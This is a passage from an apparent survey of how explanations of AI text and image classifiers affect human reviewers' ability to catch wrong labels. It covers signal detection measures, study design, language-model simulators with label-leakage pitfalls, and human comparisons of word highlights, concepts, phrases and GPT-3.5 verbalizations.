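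Time per correct judgement can also be misleading. Even in the balanced test, highlights reduced it from about 83 seconds to 68, but people using them accepted 45 percent of the wrong answers instead of 28 percent.

One misjudged answer suggests why. A passage about an American football game described three field goals by the same kicker in the fourth quarter. The model marked two of them, missed the third and answered "two". The highlights led readers to the evidence the model had used, but the evidence of its mistake was in the sentence it had left unmarked.

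Nguyen and colleagues applied the formula to five language models on 17 sets of questions and estimated that highlights would raise people's accuracy by 3.33 points on average. They estimated a loss of 2.17 points on the one set where the models were right only 47 to 72 percent of the time. These estimates include a benefit unrelated to reviewing, because asking the models to mark facts made their answers more accurate. The estimates also depend on people who see mostly correct answers being as alert as participants who saw errors half the time.

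The break-even point is a rough estimate. With about 30 people in each group and large differences between individuals, the gain on correct answers could easily be chance, though the loss on wrong ones is harder to dismiss. The researchers also counted an answer as rejected if a participant took more than two minutes. The group without highlights was slower, so it probably ran out of time more often, which would raise its *r* and lower its *a*. This could account for part of the difference, depending on how often it happened.

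### Better detection or more suspicion

Suppose a new explanation raises *r* from 55 to 70 percent. Reviewers may have become better at recognising errors, or they may just be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these possibilities by treating a wrong label as a signal and the rejection of a correct label as a false alarm:

*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(*r*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)

*c* = −½ × [Φ⁻¹(*r*) + Φ⁻¹(1 − *a*)]

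The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. *d*′ measures how well people tell wrong labels from correct ones. Someone who rejects 70 percent of wrong labels and 70 percent of correct ones has a *d*′ of 0, even though they catch most of the errors. *c* measures how much evidence of an error people want before they reject a label.

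Nguyen and colleagues' averages give a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 1.39 without highlights and 1.14 with them, while response bias (*c*) rises from 0.11 to 0.45. The highlights made people more willing to accept answers, and probably slightly worse at telling good answers from bad.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them had help from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity (*d*′) differed significantly between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there. Their threshold was lower by 0.19 with the recommendation alone and by 0.34 when it came with an explanation. People who knew more about the subject did better at the task, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

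*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports separate figures for right and wrong advice, and they show the same pattern. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9 to 74.6 percent, while rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 percent, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

A reviewer's best threshold depends on the setting. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), on testing how well people use AI at work, gives a formula that translates to reviewing as

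*β* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [stakes for a correct label / stakes for a wrong label]

A reviewer should reject a label when the evidence is more than *β* times as likely to appear with a wrong label as with a correct one. The threshold *β* depends on how often the model is right and on the stakes, which are the value of deciding correctly plus the harm of deciding incorrectly. If the model is right 90 percent of the time and the stakes are the same for correct and wrong labels, *β* is 9. If the stakes are nine times as high for wrong labels, *β* falls to 1. A reviewer relies too much on the model if their threshold is too high for the stakes, and is too suspicious if it is too low.

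Calculating *d*′ for one person needs a small correction, because Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 0 and 100 percent. Someone who rejects all three wrong labels in a test gets a rate of (3 + 0.5) / (3 + 1), or 87.5 percent, instead of 100 percent.

### Scoring an explanation by the decision it improves

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose building the comparison with accepting every model decision into the evaluation from the start. Before testing an explanation, researchers must state what the person is deciding, which facts determine the right decision, and how much each outcome is worth. They then score the explanation by how much it could improve that decision.

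A hypothetical fraud classifier is right 90 percent of the time. A reviewer accepts or rejects each of its labels and scores one point for each correct decision.

| Decision-maker | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Someone who accepts every label | 90.0% |
| A perfectly rational reader of the emails | 98.0% |
| Reviewers who see only the label (*a* = 90%, *r* = 55%) | 86.5% |
| Reviewers who also see an explanation (*a* = 93%, *r* = 68%) | 90.5% |

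Guo and colleagues define three values. The **theoretic value** is the gap between the rational reader's score and the score of the best decision made without seeing the case, here 98 − 90 = 8 points. If this gap is tiny, no explanation can help much, so there is little point in running the study.

The **human-complementary value** is the part of the possible gain that people's existing decisions don't supply. To find it, we ask how well the rational decision-maker would do with only the label-only reviewers' verdicts. Out of 1,000 labels, those reviewers reject 55 wrong ones and 90 correct ones, so a rejection is more likely to be mistaken than justified. The rational decision-maker would therefore ignore the rejections and accept every label. The verdicts add nothing to the 90 percent baseline, so all 8 points of the possible gain are still available.

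The **behavioural value** is the improvement the explanation produces with real people, 90.5 − 86.5 = 4 points, or half of the theoretic value. Of those 4 points, 3.5 only bring reviewers up to the 90 they would score by accepting every decision.

Whether reviewers are worth having depends on the penalties for each kind of error. If accepting a wrong label loses five points and rejecting a correct one loses one, even reviewers with the label alone are well worth having. They lose 315 points per 1,000 emails, compared with 500 for accepting everything. Reviewers with the explanation lose 223.

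Guo and colleagues used the method to re-analyse two text experiments. In judging deceptive hotel reviews, people's own decisions captured only about a fifth of the possible gain, which left plenty of room for help. In the sentiment task, the explanations added almost no information about the right answer beyond what people's decisions already contained. Guo and colleagues argue that this would have predicted the disappointing result, and recommend piloting a task without explanations first.

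The method has practical limits. It requires the correct answers and a sensible estimate of what a rational reader could learn from a text. With long texts, the estimate can be spuriously perfect, so researchers have to group similar texts first. The theoretic value is also the same for every explanation of the same decision, since it depends only on the task. To choose between word highlights and concepts, researchers still have to compare the behavioural values by randomly assigning people different explanations and counting their mistakes.

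### A fair comparison

Most of the ways to get that comparison wrong involve changing something else along with the explanation.

Both kinds of explanation should describe the same model. If the concepts came from a concept bottleneck model and the highlights from an ordinary classifier, the two models would make different mistakes. Researchers can avoid this by computing word highlights for the bottleneck model through word deletion, which works on any classifier.

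Every condition should use the same items, as when Ramaswamy and colleagues compared lists of 8, 16 and 32 concepts with example images. The difficulty of the items also matters. Before choosing emails for their main study, Bogani and colleagues had 150 people classify 20 each without help to find out which were hard. Vasconcelos and colleagues spread the AI's errors over different types of maze so that participants couldn't learn which type to distrust. Preparing the items can also remove evidence. Bogani and colleagues understandably deleted the senders' addresses to anonymise their emails, but a real reviewer would look at the address first.

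Matching the information that the two groups receive is harder. A sentence stating that IT departments never ask for passwords adds a fact that no highlight contains. If the sentence helps, the reason may be the fact rather than the format, which the researchers could test by putting the same fact in everyone's instructions. If the goal is to learn whether concepts work better as a display, the highlights group should also get the definitions of the concepts. If the goal is to choose which finished product to buy, each format can keep its natural advantages, but then little can be learned about why one did better.

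**Matched length** means giving people a similar amount to read with each type of explanation, such as six highlighted phrases and six concepts. A study that compares six concepts with forty highlighted words partly measures the effect of clutter.

Every comparison also needs a **label-only condition**, in which people see the model's decision without an explanation. In *PiMRef*'s user study, one group saw plain emails and the other saw emails with the system's explanations, so we can't tell how much of any difference a warning alone would have produced. Comparisons also need a group that sees only the text, to show whether the AI helps at all.

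Some researchers ask people for a decision before showing them the AI's advice and again afterwards. Twenty of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* used a multi-step design of this sort. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the correct answer and switches to the AI's wrong one. That is narrower than counting every wrong label a person accepts, because it excludes people who would have made the same mistake alone. If the person and the AI agree from the start, the method can't show whether the person relied on the AI. Deciding first also makes people think harder about the advice, so the results may not apply to a moderator who sees the label immediately.

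Finally, a study needs **errors in both labels and reasons**. Suppose the mailbox notice from the first example really is fraudulent and the mileage email is genuine, and the classifier labels both fraudulent:

| Email | Reason shown | Label | Reason | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox notice | Asks for a password | Right | True of the email | Accept both |
| Mailbox notice | Asks for bank details | Right | False | Accept the label, reject the reason |
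| Mileage email | Asks the recipient to open an attachment | Wrong | True of the email | Reject the label despite the accurate reason |
| Mileage email | Puts the recipient under time pressure | Wrong | False | Reject both |

In a study with only the first and last rows, people could score well by rejecting the label whenever the reason is false. Pafla and colleagues call for tests of the middle two, since the explanations in their experiment always supported the AI's answer. People may struggle with the second row. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) cites an experiment in which most people who saw a correct decision with a flawed explanation tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the AI.

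Planted errors give researchers control, but an altered reason no longer comes from the model and may be easier to spot than a real mistake. Ideally, a study would include both planted and real errors and report them separately. Asking about the reason on every item is also a problem because it forces people to study the explanation, as forward simulation does. Researchers could put that question to a separate group.

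### How many wrong labels a study needs

Since only wrong labels count towards error detection, a study can have many participants and still have little data on it. Suppose reviewers who see only the label reject 55 percent of wrong ones, and researchers want to know whether an explanation raises this to 68 percent. They accept a 5 percent risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist, and want an 80 percent chance of detecting the real one. The number of judgements of wrong labels needed in each group is

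*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.55 × 0.45 + 0.68 × 0.32] / (0.68 − 0.55)² ≈ 216

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent level and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. Halving the difference to 6.5 points raises the number to about 900.

These have to be independent judgements. Several judgements by the same person are not, because some people are careful or suspicious throughout. If each person judges *m* wrong labels and *ρ* is the correlation between one person's judgements, the requirement grows by a factor of

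1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With eight wrong labels per person and a modest *ρ* of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, so the study needs about 367 judgements in each group, or 46 people instead of 27. The choice of emails also adds uncertainty. Eight wrong labels are a small sample of a classifier's mistakes, however many people judge them, so it is better to give different participants different mistakes.

If errors occurred at their natural rate, a study would need far more judgements. Bogani and colleagues' classifier got 74 of 967 emails wrong, so collecting 216 judgements of wrong labels would take about 2,800 judgements in each group. This is why researchers usually include extra errors, and why some have started to use language models as simulated reviewers. But extra errors can make people more suspicious than they would be at work. Reporting *a* and *r* separately lets readers recalculate the overall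 accuracy for a realistic *p*, but it can't correct for this change in behaviour.

Adding more emails cannot compensate for having very few people in a study. At *ρ* = 0.1, ten people provide the equivalent of at most 100 independent judgements, even if each reviews thousands of wrong labels.

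## Using language models in place of human reviewers

Comparing several kinds of explanation fairly can take thousands of human judgements. Some researchers therefore run forward simulation with a language model instead of people. They give the explanations to the model, which they call the simulator, and ask it to predict the classifier's output. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sent GPT-4o-mini more than 23,000 prompts, with 20 predictions per prompt, for about $7.

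Earlier attempts gave reasons for caution. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that a simulator can predict a model's output without learning anything about the model, by guessing from the input alone or because the explanation reveals the answer. *ALMANACS* (2023), an automated test of four kinds of explanation, found that on average none of them helped a simulator predict the behavior of two language models.

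### The ConSim protocol

*ConSim* evaluates discovered concepts. Each test uses 40 texts, 20 that the classifier labelled correctly and 20 that it labelled wrongly. The researchers divide the texts at random between learning and testing.

1. **Introduction:** The simulator gets a description of the task and the possible labels. It may also get a list of concepts, each described by the five words that activate it most, and the concepts that matter for each label.
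2. **Learning phase:** The simulator sees 20 texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with the concepts that contributed to each label.
3. **Test phase:** The simulator labels the other 20 texts. It gets no explanations of these, because an explanation could reveal the label.

The score is the share of test texts on which the simulator and the classifier agree. Since about half of the classifier's labels are wrong, a simulator that always gave the true label would score about 50 percent.

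Two baselines leave out the concepts. One contains only the introduction, and the other adds the 20 labelled examples, so the researchers can separate the effect of the concepts from that of the examples.

They also ran every version with hidden class names. One dataset consists of short biographies to sort by profession, and a language model can usually recognise a surgeon's biography without any explanation. They replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0" to stop the model from answering that way. The simulator then has to work out what Class_0 means from the examples and concepts.

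### Which concepts ranked highest

Scores from different datasets aren't comparable, so Poché, Jacovi and their team compared methods only where everything else was the same. They ranked each method by how many of the others it beat in at least half of these matched comparisons. GPT-4o-mini produced these rankings:

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
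| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Independent component analysis | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Single neurons as concepts | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Principal component analysis | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Singular value decomposition | 7 | 6 | 6 |

All the methods except the single neurons and the baseline describe the classifier's activations as mixtures of directions. NMF adds directions but never subtracts them, and a sparse autoencoder uses only a few at a time. The two lowest-ranked methods pack as much information as possible into a few directions, which probably makes each direction harder to describe in five words. NMF needs activations that are never negative, so the researchers could test it on only two of their five classifiers.

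Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 gave similar rankings on a smaller set of tests. But the concepts helped only when the class names were hidden. With real names, GPT-4o-mini scored about the same with or without the concepts, and Poché and colleagues suspected that it was not using them.

### Adding word scores and written rationales

In September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues) repeated the experiment with six datasets and four newer simulators. The ranking was broadly the same. Sparse autoencoders, independent component analysis and a variant of NMF did better than giving no explanation, and the other two methods were again near the bottom.

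The replication also tested word scores and written rationales. The team compared ten ways of scoring words, found no reliable difference between them and used LIME. A small language model wrote the rationales. With real class names, explanations changed the scores as follows, compared with the same prompts without explanations:

| Simulator | Concepts (three prompt types) | Word scores | Rationales |
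|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better in all three | Better | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better in all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better in two | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse in two | Worse | Worse |

The first three simulators scored between 64 and 68 percent on average, and concepts generally added one to three points. Word scores and rationales added less or nothing. Llama was the weakest simulator, so its results may reflect trouble with longer prompts.

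Concepts seem to work slightly better here, but the prompts didn't contain equivalent information. Every concept prompt summarised which concepts mattered for each label, whereas the word scores and rationales explained only the individual learning examples. It would have been fairer to compare concepts with a list of the most influential words for each label.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the classifier

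Poché and colleagues propose a shortcut hypothesis to explain the small gains: the simulator mostly labels the texts from its own knowledge, and the explanations change little. On several datasets, simulators scored above 70 percent when they had only the task description and the class names. Even a simulator that agreed with all of the classifier's correct labels would have to reproduce 40 percent of its mistakes to reach 70 percent:

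0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%

The language model had not seen any of the classifier's predictions, so it presumably made the same mistakes because the same texts misled both models. For example, a surgeon's biography that mostly describes running a clinic could lead either model to label the surgeon a physician.

The shortcut is clearer in the IMDB reviews. When the prompt gave only the class names, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90 percent of reviews. Across all the prompts, the simulators agreed with the classifier on 45 to 53 percent of reviews, about as often as the true labels did.

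Changing the explanation often did not change the scores, even when one explanation was clearly better. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, singular value decomposition described dentists by a concept that counted against the label, with words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor", while the sparse autoencoder's concept for dentists included "Dentistry" and "teeth". Yet both methods averaged 71.2 percent on these biographies. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate another classifier, even where it disagreed, generally lowered the scores.

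The explanations may have contained little the simulators could use, so these results don't prove that the simulators ignored them. The clearest gains came on online comments with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Without explanations, simulators did worse on these comments than elsewhere, so they had more room to improve.

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) notes that tests with people have the same weakness. A simulator trained on many film reviews may make this weakness worse.

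### Winning by giving away the class names

Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues demonstrated the new shortcut with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is the name of a class. If the hidden label Class_0 stands for surgeons, the explanation of Class_0 is "surgeon". This is label leakage, because the explanation reveals what the label means without describing how the classifier recognises a surgeon.

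With real class names, the baseline changed scores by an average of 0.2 points compared with no explanation, which could be chance. With hidden names, it scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the sparse autoencoder, the best real concept method. The sparse autoencoder's advantage over no explanation was therefore about 11.6 points, and leakage could account for all of it.

Suppose a fraud classifier's two labels become Class_0 and Class_1. A simulator that knows which one means fraud agrees with the classifier on 70 percent of test emails, using only its own knowledge of scams. Without names, examples or explanations, it has to guess which label means fraud. If it guesses wrongly, all its answers are reversed and it agrees on 30 percent. Its expected score is

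0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

Adding the concept "scam" to Class_1 raises the score to 70 percent, although it gives the simulator no information about which features of an email the classifier uses. If the classifier relied on missing greetings, the faithful concept "no greeting" might score lower, because a simulator that kept classifying emails by their content would still lack a clear sign of which class was fraud. Labelled examples in the learning phase would help the simulator identify the fraud class, so leaking it through the word "scam" would raise the score less there.

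A test with hidden class names could favour semantic explanations over word highlights even if they conveyed no more about the classifier. A concept that summarises a class is likely to use words close to the class name. In *ConSim*'s sample prompt, the words for one concept are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth". Highlights in individual biographies can also reveal the profession, but the simulator has to infer it from several texts. The replication didn't test word scores with hidden names, so the size of this advantage is unknown. This advantage wouldn't help a human reviewer, who already sees the label "fraudulent" on the screen.

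Removing class names from the concepts wouldn't solve the problem, since "teeth" identifies a dentist almost as well as "dentist" does. Removing words like "teeth" too would discard legitimate information, because a classifier of professions may well rely on them.

Hase and colleagues had proposed a correction for a related leak, in which the explanation of a prediction gives away that same prediction. They first check whether the simulator can name the output from the explanation alone, and then average the gains from the two groups of explanations:

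adjusted score = ½ × (gain from leaking explanations + gain from non-leaking explanations)

The gain from an explanation is the simulator's accuracy with the input and the explanation minus its accuracy with the input alone. One method's explanations let the simulator predict 99.97 percent of outputs on a test of logical relations between sentences, but the method's score was only 4.3 points after adjustment for explanations that leak the output. ConSim prevents this kind of leak by withholding explanations in the test phase, but a concept can still reveal what a hidden label means during learning.

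### Making the test harder to cheat

Poché and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts, or a similar baseline, whenever a test hides the class names. If a concept method doesn't outperform that baseline, the test hasn't shown that the method conveys anything beyond the names.

They also recommend testing more of the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier mislabeled 80 percent of the test examples, a simulator that always gave the true label would match it only 20 percent of the time, so researchers would no longer mistake solving the task for understanding the classifier. New or difficult tasks would also make this shortcut less effective. Researchers should use several simulators, preferably strong ones, report each one's results separately, and repeat the test enough times to get stable estimates of the size and significance of the gains.

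The simulators in the replication had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations. They might also solve the task more accurately, which would make them worse at predicting a classifier's mistakes unless they followed the explanation.

### How closely simulators match people

Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank the concept methods as GPT-4o-mini did. For support, they mainly cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024), which gave seven language models the tasks from an earlier human study comparing two kinds of explanation for predictions about drink-driving limits and chemical safety. The best models reproduced six of the human study's nine statistical results. They did well at predicting outputs but poorly at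 matching people's confidence. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this was a single study, and that reproducing an effect did not show that models would rank several explanations as people do. It compares 14 models with people across five studies.

A direct comparison of people and language-model judges is less encouraging. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions. Seeing GPT-4's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Across a wider set of explanations, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of that gain may have come from the judges answering more often, since they could decline to guess. On the questions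 that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin flips.

An explanation can also score high because it gives information about the task rather than the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations of models' answers to questions about a passage. Naming the most influential word barely changed a judge's accuracy in predicting those answers, while naming the most influential sentence added 10 to 17 points and giving the model's step-by-step reasoning added 18 to 24. But the reasoning from one model, Llama, added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's own answers and 18.2 when it predicted other models' answers. About three-quarters of the benefit therefore didn't depend on whose reasoning it was, which weakens the case for larger units of meaning.

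The remaining quarter may be real information about the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) likewise found that models' explanations of their own answers helped a simulator predict them and contained information an outside observer lacked. If researchers control for leakage, they can therefore use simulators to find explanations worth testing on people.

Language models can't replace human reviewers in this test. A simulator receives word scores as text, so unlike a person, it can't misread a shade of red because the word is long. It may also use a list of 32 concepts that a person would skim. Most importantly, neither ConSim nor its replication showed the simulator a label and asked whether to accept it, so neither measured error detection.

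## Studies that compare word highlights with semantic explanations

Researchers have tested the two kinds of explanation on people since 2017. Most of these studies predate 2025 and used classifiers that few developers would choose today. Participants usually guessed what the model would output or said which explanation they preferred. They rarely had to decide whether a label was wrong, which is what a reviewer has to do.

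### What an image classifier relies on

The best-known comparison, by Kim and colleagues, is weaker than it looks. They made sets of pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed at the bottom. In one set the caption always named the object, and in another a random word always replaced the name. They trained a network on each set and tested it on pictures without captions. If its accuracy stayed high, it must have been using the picture. The networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, no matter how misleading the captions had been, but for cucumbers their reliance on the picture varied from network to network.

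Fifty people recruited online used highlighted pixels to judge whether a network relied more on a picture or its caption. Each person did six tasks about a single network, covering three kinds of object and two highlighting methods. In each task they saw four highlighted pictures, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network on 10-point scales, and said how confident they were. They answered correctly 52 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one highlighting method led people to the right cue, the other did not.

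There is much less evidence for the other half of the comparison. Yeh and colleagues, whose review Been Kim co-wrote, say that people were almost always right when they saw concept scores. But the original paper describes no such group, only 50 participants who saw highlights. The researchers tested the concept scores without participants, by comparing them with the networks' accuracy on pictures without captions, and the two matched closely. The contrast with 52 percent therefore comes from one sentence in the later review, which gives no exact figure for people who saw concept scores.

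People would probably do well with the scores, since they would only have to see which of two is larger. But that would be little evidence that a reviewer could use the scores to reject a wrong label.

*CRAFT*, from 2023, makes a proper comparison, also on images. Participants studied pictures with a classifier's predictions and one kind of explanation, and tried to infer the rule behind the predictions. They then predicted the classifier's output on new pictures. The usefulness score is their average accuracy over three sessions, divided by the accuracy of people who trained without explanations, so a score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

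There were three tasks. Telling huskies from wolves tested whether people could spot a bias in the classifier. Sorting leaves tested whether they could pick up a visual strategy that is hard for non-experts. Telling red foxes from kit foxes tested whether they could understand complicated failures. Averaging the three sessions gives these accuracies:

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red or kit fox |
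|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Concepts from ACE, an older method | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT concepts | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT concepts with their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

On huskies and wolves, the full CRAFT display had a usefulness score of 1.53 (94.5 / 61.6), compared with 1.34 for the best heatmap. Most of that lead came from showing people where each concept was. Without the locations, concepts beat the heatmap by only about two points. On leaves, the full display scored only slightly higher than SmoothGrad, and the older concept method did worse than either heatmap.

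The fox task is the most relevant to a reviewer because it was about the classifier's failures. None of the methods in the table helped with it, and people who had trained with concepts did worse than people who had trained without explanations. The best heatmap method tested, a plain gradient, only matched the group without explanations.

One of *CRAFT*'s illustrations shows why researchers still expect concepts to expose errors. A network labelled a photo of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". A heatmap shows which part of the photo mattered. CRAFT found two concepts that its developers interpreted as "dirt" and "ski pants", which are common in photos of people shovelling snow. The name "ski pants" makes the mistake obvious in a way that a red patch on the astronaut's legs doesn't. But the developers chose this photo and named the concepts themselves, and people can see that "shovel" is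 wrong without an explanation.

### Phrases instead of single words

For text, the smallest step up from a word is a phrase. Rajagopal, Balachandran and colleagues (2021), in *SELFEXPLAIN*, built a classifier that scores the phrases of a sentence as part of making its prediction. It works like this:

1. A grammar parser divides the sentence into phrases, some nested inside others. "The good soup" is one phrase and "good" is another.
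2. The network turns each word into a list of numbers. The average over a phrase's words, **u**ⱼ, represents phrase *j*, and a separate list, **u**ₛ, represents the whole sentence.
3. For each phrase, the classifier computes label probabilities from the difference between the two lists. These are meant to show what it would have predicted without the phrase.
4. The phrase's relevance is the drop in the probability of the predicted label.

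In symbols, the probabilities without phrase *j* are

**s**ⱼ = softmax(*W*(*g*(**u**ⱼ) − *g*(**u**ₛ)) + *b*)

where *g* replaces negative numbers with zero, *W* and *b* are learned weights, and softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 for the full sentence and 0.40 without "the good soup", the phrase's relevance is 0.55.

Subtracting one list of numbers from another only approximates deleting the phrase, because the list the network produces for each word already contains information about the words around it.

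SelfExplain also shows phrases from other texts. It stores every phrase in the training data and retrieves the ones whose lists of numbers are most similar to that of the sentence. For the sentence about good soup, it retrieves "great food" and "excellent taste". During training, the developers minimise three errors at once:

total error = label error + *α* × error from retrieved phrases + *β* × error from the sentence's own phrases

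The classifier therefore learns to predict the label from both sets of phrases. This did not make it less accurate. On sentences from film reviews, the version based on the language model RoBERTa was right 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 94.8 percent for plain RoBERTa.

Fourteen computer science graduate students then compared SelfExplain's explanations of 50 of these sentences with word highlights based on gradients and with training examples chosen for their influence on the prediction. Rajagopal and colleagues report that the students found SelfExplain's justification of the prediction adequate 32 percent more often and its explanations the most understandable 29 percent more often. The students also said they trusted SelfExplain more.

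However, the screen showed the true label next to the predicted one, so the judges never had to work out whether a prediction was right. We therefore can't tell from their answers whether phrases would have helped them check predictions. The comparison also changed more than the length of the highlighted text. SelfExplain showed phrases from the training data as well as phrases from the sentence, and either could have impressed the judges.

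Some of SelfExplain's explanations would be hard to use for checking. One reviewer called a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but still rather heart-warming, and the classifier correctly labelled the sentence positive. The top phrases were "corny", "schmaltzy" and "of heart". Someone who took the first two as the evidence would expect a negative label. Another reviewer complained of "the lack of a compelling or comprehensible narrative". SelfExplain picked out "comprehensible" and "the lack of" separately, just as word highlights can separate "not" from "good". Dividing a sentence by its grammar gives larger units, but the highest-scoring ones aren't always large enough to make sense alone.

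Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a forward simulation test. They chose 16 sentences, with equal numbers of correct positive, correct negative, wrong positive and wrong negative predictions. Three judges predicted the classifier's output with and without the explanation. Seeing the explanation improved their accuracy by an average of 22 percent. Half of the classifier's predictions were wrong, so the judges couldn't do well just by labelling the sentences correctly. But the test produced only 48 judgements per condition. It also can't show whether phrases are better than word highlights, because no one saw highlights.

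The retrieved phrases may also have given away the answer. In a separate automated test, a classifier given only these phrases predicted the right label 93 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for one given the full sentences. Rajagopal and colleagues think this is because the phrases clarify the text. Label leakage is another likely reason, since SelfExplain learned to retrieve phrases that predict the label. In another version of the model, the label computed from the retrieved phrases always matched the classifier's final label. If the classifier wrongly labels a complaint about soup as positive, the reviewer will therefore probably see a phrase like "great food" beside it.

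The sentence's own phrases have better support as evidence. Removing the top phrases from 50 sentences reduced people's accuracy in labelling them by 7 percent and the classifier's by about 14 percent, so the phrases mattered to both.

### The same word scores in three formats

To learn whether the form of an explanation matters, researchers need to hold the classifier and its scores fixed. Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*, came close to this. They took one classifier for film reviews and one for news topics, both based on the language model BERT, and computed word scores for 80 reviews and 120 news items using Integrated Gradients. They presented the scores in three ways:

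- **Heatmap:** colour on each word.
- **Template:** a ready-made sentence that names the highest-scoring words and groups of words.
- **Free wording:** a paragraph by GPT-3.5, which received each word with its score in brackets and instructions for interpreting the scores.

For the film reviews, the researchers added passages that a separate system had picked out. Ten people with a background in computational linguistics guessed the classifier's label from texts shown with one explanation at a time, and seven of them judged each item.

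| Explanation | Film reviews, all | Film reviews, classifier wrong | News, all | News, classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 74.5% | 79.8% | 70.2% |
| Selected passages | 85.9% | 58.4% | – | – |
| Template | 87.5% | 63.9% | 79.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 94.1% | 84.7% | 77.6% | 64.5% |

The film reviews have only two labels, so someone who ignored the explanation and labelled every review correctly would score zero in the third column of the table. People clearly learned something about the classifier from all four formats. GPT-3.5's wording worked best on film reviews, by about ten points when the classifier was wrong, but it worked less well than the heatmap on news.

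Participants rated GPT-3.5's paragraphs easier to understand than heatmaps on both film reviews (5.9 versus 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 7) and news (5.8 versus 5.0). They also found the paragraphs more helpful for guessing the label on both, even though their guesses on news were worst with the paragraphs.

These popular paragraphs did not always report the scores accurately. In one case, GPT-3.5 changed "good premise" to "bad premise". In another, it named "group" and "growth" as important, although they had some of the lowest scores in the text. It also tended to skip high-scoring words that would look odd as reasons, such as function words. The templates were duller but faithful to the scores by design. Whether the scores themselves were faithful to the classifier is a separate question for all three formats.

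GPT-3.5's explanations sometimes included doubts about the prediction, such as "unclear why the classifier predicted this article as 'Business'", although Feldhus and colleagues had not asked for them. These doubts appeared in explanations of 55 percent of the wrong predictions on film reviews and 23 percent of those on news, but hardly ever in explanations of correct predictions. They may explain part of GPT-3.5's lead on film reviews, since a participant who reads that the classifier seems to be wrong can guess the opposite of the true label.

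A reviewer would find a warning like that useful. But it is a second model's judgement of the text, not an explanation of the first model, and an organisation could get it more directly by asking the second model to label the text. The warning might also be the part of the paragraph that helps most with catching errors, in which case the wording of the scores would account for little of the benefit.

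The study has other limitations. GPT-3.5 knew the predicted label, and although the researchers deleted that label and close synonyms from its paragraphs, the remaining wording could still hint at it. No group saw the texts without an explanation. In a questionnaire afterwards, eight participants rated GPT-3.5's paragraphs only 3 out of 5 for helping them detect wrong predictions, and the templates 2.6.

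### Fake reviews and the preference for reasons

The newest direct comparison, from October 2026, is much larger but measured only people's preferences. Naveed and colleagues developed MIND-X, a method that bases written explanations on how ordinary people judge a text. They turned the cues from their ten interviews into instructions for ChatGPT 5.0.

ChatGPT first labelled a review real or fake and gave at least two or three reasons, each linking a cue to how a person might perceive it and explaining why that affected the label. A second prompt instructed it to turn this output into a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language" for a shopper. For this step, it had only its earlier output, not the review.

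The researchers recruited 192 people online and kept the 166 who passed all the attention checks. Each participant spent at least two minutes on each of the same six reviews. Each review appeared with two explanations, one written by ChatGPT and one made of highlighted words. Participants compared the two formats on 13 statements, such as "I found the explanation easier to understand", using a five-point scale from "much better" for one format to "much better" for the other.

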